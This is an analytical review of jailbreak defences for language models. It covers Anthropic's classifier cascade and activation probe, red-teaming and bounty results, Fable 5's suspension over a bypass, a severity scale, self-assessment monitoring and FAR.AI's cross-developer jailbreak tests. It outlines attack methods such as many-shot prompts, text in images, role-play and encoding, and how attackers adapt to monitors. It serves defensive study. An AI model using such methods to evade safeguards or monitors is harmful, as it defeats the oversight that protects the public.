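Two conversations can open with the same harmless question about laboratory safety before one of them turns to weapons. Anthropic labels only whole conversations, so the same opening appears in one conversation labeled harmful and one labeled harmless, and ordinary training would push the probe toward rating it 50%. With the weights, a token that scores −4 counts about 1/400 as much as one that scores 2. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm later in a harmless conversation is penalized heavily.

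When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines it too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a score of 2 (an 88% probability of harm) and the classifier gives −3 (about 5%), the combined score is −0.25 (about 44%). The system blocks the exchange if the combined score exceeds its threshold. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Pairing two separate classifiers helped less because they agreed more often, including when they were wrong.

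Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that a user can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible for attacks that depend on wording, but it does not make the probe safe against someone who can keep testing prompts on the complete system, because that person does not need to know why a prompt gets through.

### What the new figures measure

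The table puts the four systems side by side. A serious jailbreak here is one that meets the definition of a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as deployed | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
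| Two-stage cascade, no probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, has two abstracts with different figures. The one on the ICLR poster page reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 attack attempts. These figures are for the cascade without a probe. The abstract in the conference proceedings covers the final system and reports a 40-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. Both reductions are relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the first generation.

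The clearest achievement is the lower computing cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the January 2025 system. A 1% increase gives a company little financial reason to leave the system off.

Anthropic's final system refused only 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the first paper, but that earlier figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations. The first generation refused only 0.073% of traffic once deployed, so by that comparison the drop is about a third. The cascade without a probe refused even less than the final system. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system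 refused, so some of the refusals were presumably correct.

A low average rate of false flags can again hide a high rate among specialists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They do not publish the final system's rate for chemists or biologists, who are the users most likely to have harmless requests flagged.

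Red teamers worked on the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. It did not get the model to answer all eight questions, even at half the detail. One discovery is too few to show that this system is stronger than the other two exchange designs. Results from all three designs give stronger evidence of an improvement over the old system. Red teamers found eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, while the old rate would have produced 18 or 19. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed the rewards, some of the questions and the guarded model between tests.

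The bounty results understate what the most capable attackers could do. None of the several hundred people who tried for the reward found a jailbreak for the cascade that drew answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Images, long prompts and unprotected subjects

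Anthropic designed the classifiers around harmful subjects rather than around images or long prompts. Whether they also stop jailbreaks that use either one depends on which inputs they can process and what Anthropic trained them on.

The case that the classifiers work against image jailbreaks rests mostly on inference. The variations Sharma and colleagues describe are changes to text, such as translation and paraphrase. Some participants in the first red-teaming program tried writing requests inside pictures, but the paper gives no separate success rate for those attempts. Neither paper reports testing requests in which a picture and text are harmful only together. This gap matters because Anthropic's models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 of September 2026, accept images, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub.

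The design offers some protection even without training on pictures. A classifier that reads the written answer can stop forbidden instructions however the user sent the request. The probe may help too, since anything the model takes from a picture passes through the activations that the probe reads. But the link between recognizing danger in a picture and refusing is often weak, and a probe trained on text might respond just as weakly. Running a set of harmful requests with pictures, once with the classifiers on and once with them off, would largely show how much they help.

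The evidence on long prompts is better. Sharma and colleagues generated long attacks as training data for the prototype. They left this data out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the harmless examples made the same way were too similar to the harmful ones. Other long examples evidently remained, since the researchers mention removing those over 100,000 tokens for one set of experiments. The later test set also used techniques from 2024 research on many-shot jailbreaks. Output classifiers have an advantage against these attacks because they never read the invented examples in the prompt.

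An exchange classifier loses part of this advantage. It reads the prompt together with the answer, so a very long prompt could distract it as it distracts the chat model, but hundreds of examples about weapons would also give it more to detect. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company could run an exchange classifier alongside an output classifier, but they tested the exchange classifier alone for simplicity. They also cut the conversations in their main probe tests to 20,000 tokens, close to the average Claude.ai prompt of about 19,000 tokens reported by Sharma and colleagues. The strongest many-shot prompts against Claude 2.0 had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the published results do not show how well the probe works at that length.

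The classifiers' firmest limit is the range of subjects they cover. The prototype and the 2026 systems covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the public challenge covered chemical weapons, and the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company has since used similar classifiers on Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity as well as biology. None of these classifiers covers fraud or harassment, so Claude still depends on its own refusals when a many-shot prompt asks for help with either.

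A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million chats with its models over eleven months without the bioweapon classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Red teaming the classifiers would not have found this gap in coverage.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

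Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025 relied partly on the idea that a successful jailbreak makes a model's answers worse. A model that has to decode a disguised request and disguise its reply has less capacity left for the science. In the public challenge, answers that passed the grader usually contained fewer of the expected details than those of an unguarded model, partly because participants moved on as soon as they passed. Cunningham and colleagues found a larger effect when they tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with the other.

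In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which tested whether this loss would persist as models improved. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science tests. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers, and 19 of the 28 used some form of code. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

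Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. At those rates, a normal score of 80% would fall to about 54% and 74%, respectively. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode disguised requests that weaker ones can't. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern with encoded requests in 2023.

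The averages can mislead because most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The loss that matters is from the few that do, and some of those considerably reduced the model's performance. But Zhu and colleagues also report that an automated attack has since evaded the deployed classifiers while leaving the model's abilities almost intact.

Multiple-choice tests may also understate the damage, because a model that understood nothing would still guess some answers correctly. The questions were harmless, so the results apply to questions about weapons only if jailbreaks affect both kinds alike. Zhu and colleagues assume this but could not easily test it in public.

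Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that demanded more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on a multi-step agentic task. Jailbreaks may therefore still hinder long practical projects more than they hinder answers to single questions.

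Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case for a leading model, the structured argument with which a developer justifies releasing it, should not assume that jailbreaks make the model less capable. A developer that claims such a loss should measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. For Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4, this means assuming that an attacker may have nearly the full model on any day when a universal jailbreak is available.

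## Claude Fable 5 and the outside tests of 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model that it rated above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Weeks earlier, Zhu and colleagues had warned that jailbroken models now keep most of their abilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model.

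### The safeguards at launch

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, ran classifiers alongside it and searched stored conversations for patterns of misuse. It required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for these searches, a policy it admitted put it at a real disadvantage with customers.

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the system told the user and passed the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback is much better than a refusal for someone with a harmless question, but it means that safety on flagged requests depends on how Opus 4.8 responds.

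Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier rates requests from 0 to 100, dangerous ones score 80 or more, and a jailbreak can lower any score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 75, a jailbreak can get a request rated 85 through by lowering its score to 65. If the classifier blocks everything above 40, the jailbreak only helps with requests rated 60 or less, none of which are dangerous. However, the lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score 50.

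A margin like this can stop new jailbreaks as long as they shift the classifier's judgment only a little, so it is closer to a general defence than training on known attacks.

The margin also affected many users. In early data, up to one in 20 Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, whereas Anthropic's weapons classifiers had refused only about one query in 2,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough because a session can contain many queries, but the gap is large. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting for a more precise classifier.

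Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems. They also blocked a large share of lower-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers were supposed to allow benign work, such as debugging and installing patches, but sometimes blocked it.

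In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for weaknesses they report, also produced none in more than 1,000 hours. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful cybersecurity requests that one outside partner sent in single messages, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques.

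The UK institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. That may be more informative than the total hours of testing, since a few specialists are the most likely to break a strong system. Anthropic had said at launch that complete resistance was probably impossible. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and eventually a universal one, and planned to detect and close them quickly.

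### The directive of June 12

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, effective immediately. The order applied inside and outside the country and included Anthropic's own foreign national employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

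The government cited national security as the reason for the directive. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, attributes the directive to concern about the models' cybersecurity abilities and reports that a discovery by Amazon prompted it. Much of the public detail about the government's case comes from Anthropic, which objected to the directive.

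Anthropic's two accounts of the attack differ somewhat. On June 12 it said that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Neither account mentions pictures, speech or a long series of examples. A codebase can be a long input, but Anthropic does not attribute the bypass to length. The attack was an ordinary written request about software, so it is relevant to image and long-context jailbreaks only as an example of how a developer repairs a safeguard.

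Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argued that the jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers nothing they could not have got from other models. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

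These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little to what an attacker could already do, but weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the method. Amazon's researchers chose the code, and a method that finds easy flaws in one program might find difficult ones in another. Anthropic states that the method exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but does not describe trying it on harder targets. The government could reasonably worry more about a gap in Fable 5's safeguards than about the same gap in GPT-5.5's, because Fable 5 was more capable.

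Anthropic also disputed a researcher's separate public claim that Fable 5 had been jailbroken. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that the company examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information already public.

### A classifier for one method

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

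The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

This success rate is for one known attack. Anthropic does not publish the number of cases, how far they differed from Amazon's original prompts, or whether anyone tried to adapt the method to the new classifier. It reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic relayed their assessment, which covers the safeguards as a whole, so it is weak evidence of what the new classifier added.

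Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Some increase was hard to avoid, because programmers constantly ask models to read code and fix what is wrong with it. OpenAI's filter for writing in pictures could look for forbidden words in an unusual place. Amazon's method, as Anthropic describes it, used no such disguise, so Anthropic had to block more of an ordinary activity. The broader blocking that catches innocent requests may well also help the new classifier hold up against rewordings.

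The new classifier was therefore a narrow fix within a much broader defence. It may have been the right response to a reported weakness, particularly since the model was offline until the government was satisfied. There was much better evidence that the launch safeguards were general, because so many testers had attacked them with methods they chose themselves.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

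Part of the dispute was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale uses four scores to assign each jailbreak one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

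- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth measures how many kinds of target or task the same method works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

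Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can find it.

The rule is sensible for judging a single output, and it favors the position Anthropic took in June. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report would presumably score zero. But a tester who gets past the safeguards and tries only an easy target could get the same score as one whose method works only on easy targets. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the risk, so the accuracy of the final score depends largely on whether they test the method on harder targets before accepting a zero.

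### Narrowing the filters

Anthropic later reduced the false alarms. For biology, it rewrote the classifier's constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. The August 7 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. It mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

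Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a similar change for cybersecurity in the next version of the model. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes this as 60% fewer false positives. That is a different measure, since interventions fell partly because the classifier makes fewer mistakes and partly because Anthropic decided to allow more. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but it still passes to a weaker model any requests to write exploits, test defences by breaking in or scan compiled programs.

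In June, Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Within months of the suspension, Anthropic had decided to permit much of the behavior it had built the extra classifier to block, though it would still block the exploit code. The change supports Anthropic's view that the June finding was minor. It also suggests that some of the false alarms programmers put up with over the summer came with little gain in safety.

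Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the new cybersecurity safeguards itself, hired two outside organizations to attack them and had Gray Swan, an AI security company, run automated attacks. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is reassuring about the worst case, but it is a weak claim because critical is the highest level on Anthropic's own scale, and the tests may still have found jailbreaks rated high. Its announcement does not give Gray Swan's success rates.

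### A model that rates its own conversations

When a classifier blocks a request, the attacker learns that the prompt failed. In October 2026 Anthropic described a monitor that gives attackers no such signal (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026). After Claude answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a sentence explaining the assessment.

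This adds under 2% to the computing required, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method. The model that wrote the answer still has its intermediate calculations for the conversation in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a short reply. A separate monitor would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning.

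On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so a disguised request that neither system detected would not count as a miss.

A 1% false-positive rate also means that most flags are wrong when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. In a million conversations, self-assessment would find 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct. Such flags would be useless for blocking conversations but can work for investigation. Each night, Anthropic groups the flags by organization and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. Harmless customers are unlikely to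 collect that many by accident, though a moderator who handles abusive material all day might.

Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two stages. First, Claude learned from example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was given the full safety rules. Claude learned only from the assessments, not from the conversations above them, so that it would not pick up bad behavior from the harmful examples. Then reinforcement learning rewarded assessments that had the right format, identified the harm correctly and gave a priority close to the stronger model's.

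Two results suggest that self-assessment is more general than classifiers that guard particular subjects. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, the model still found nearly as many of those cases, even though fraud is outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest found about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false-positive rate. Greater ability helped the defender here, whereas it had helped the attacker in many of the earlier tests. Self-assessment also partly answers Wei and colleagues' warning about weak filters, since the model monitors itself.

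Self-assessment should in principle cover pictures and very long prompts, because Claude has already processed whatever the user sent. But a long series of examples that has led the model to comply might also influence its rating of what it did. The published figures cover conversations in general, so they do not show how well self-assessment works on these inputs.

When Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, their success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which attempts failed and adjust. Using it as a hidden monitor, Anthropic has found misuse that other tools missed. 凤凰网's examples include one customer responsible for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, whom Anthropic reported to the US national center for such cases, and a group that used Claude Code to automate romance scams. The model may already have given harmful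 answers by then, so the benefit comes from stopping the account and improving the other safeguards.

### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek's new model

Anthropic's figures cannot show how its safeguards compare with those of other companies. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested several developers' models during 2026, starting in May with V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent the model requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

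V4-Pro refused every direct request. The researchers then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes. They also developed two jailbreaks themselves, in 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

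A developer that published only the first result could have reported a perfect refusal rate. DeepSeek had evidently trained V4-Pro to refuse plain requests, but that training did not stop even a public attack on its predecessor, so it was not even a narrow fix for known jailbreaks. DeepSeek also lets people download the model, and it cannot fix the copies they already have. All three attacks used text, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks that use images or long prompts, but it would be surprising if a model this easy to break with a short message resisted those much better.

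### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

In July FAR.AI ran a larger test on the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks common jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as role-play, invented authority and encoded text, which can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

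The researchers tested these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber harms. They wrote the requests with help from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and experts reviewed the more technical half. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and dropped it for that subject if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, then on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

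| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The difference between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one side and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the other is too large to be noise. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, and almost half were for Gemini, although the expert had not tailored them to either model. The true totals for these two may be higher, because the automated graders missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a check against human labels and wrongly counted only about 2% of failures as successes. The researchers ran the first stage at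 a medium reasoning setting for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and at a high one for Grok and Gemini. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the test was slightly harder for the two models that did best.

FAR.AI's $14,000 figure is a statistical bound. If three in every 1,000 random combinations worked on a model, a search of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none, so FAR.AI calculated what an attacker would spend if jailbreaks were about that common. It gives the same bound for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found nothing. The figure reflects the size of the search and cannot show whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

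The low figures also depend on the method. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok in cybersecurity at $24, while the technical report also gives an estimate of $206. The lower figure appears to be the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher one is an estimate of what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, with an allowance for near-duplicates. Both assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices because it stayed the same whichever settings the researchers chose.

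FAR.AI also tested some earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the strength of the two leaders was not new. The Opus 4.8 result also matters for Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 took over its flagged requests. The expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the number stayed about the same or rose. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened the protections for biology without making the model more resistant to the jailbreaks themselves.

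FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the results apply to the repaired system and do not show how much the classifier contributed. The test also left out harmless requests, and Fable 5 was then flagging an unusually large number of them.

The researchers deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against well-defended models. In earlier tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show good resistance to new combinations of known techniques, but the tests did not measure resistance to adaptive attacks.

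Images played a small part in the test. One of the building blocks turned text into an image, much like the screenshots OpenAI had used with GPT-4V, and each combination could include at most one such conversion. FAR.AI withheld details of which techniques worked best, and its totals do not separate attacks with images from the rest. The tests therefore offer some evidence about text in images, but very little about requests that pair a harmless image with a harmless question to produce something dangerous.

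The outside tests show even less about long prompts. Some of FAR.AI's combinations included a short version of many-shot jailbreaking, with only a few invented exchanges. When Anthropic tested the attack on Claude 2.0 with harmful requests, it rarely worked until the prompt contained dozens of examples. A model could therefore resist every short prompt in FAR.AI's collection and still be vulnerable to the longer version.
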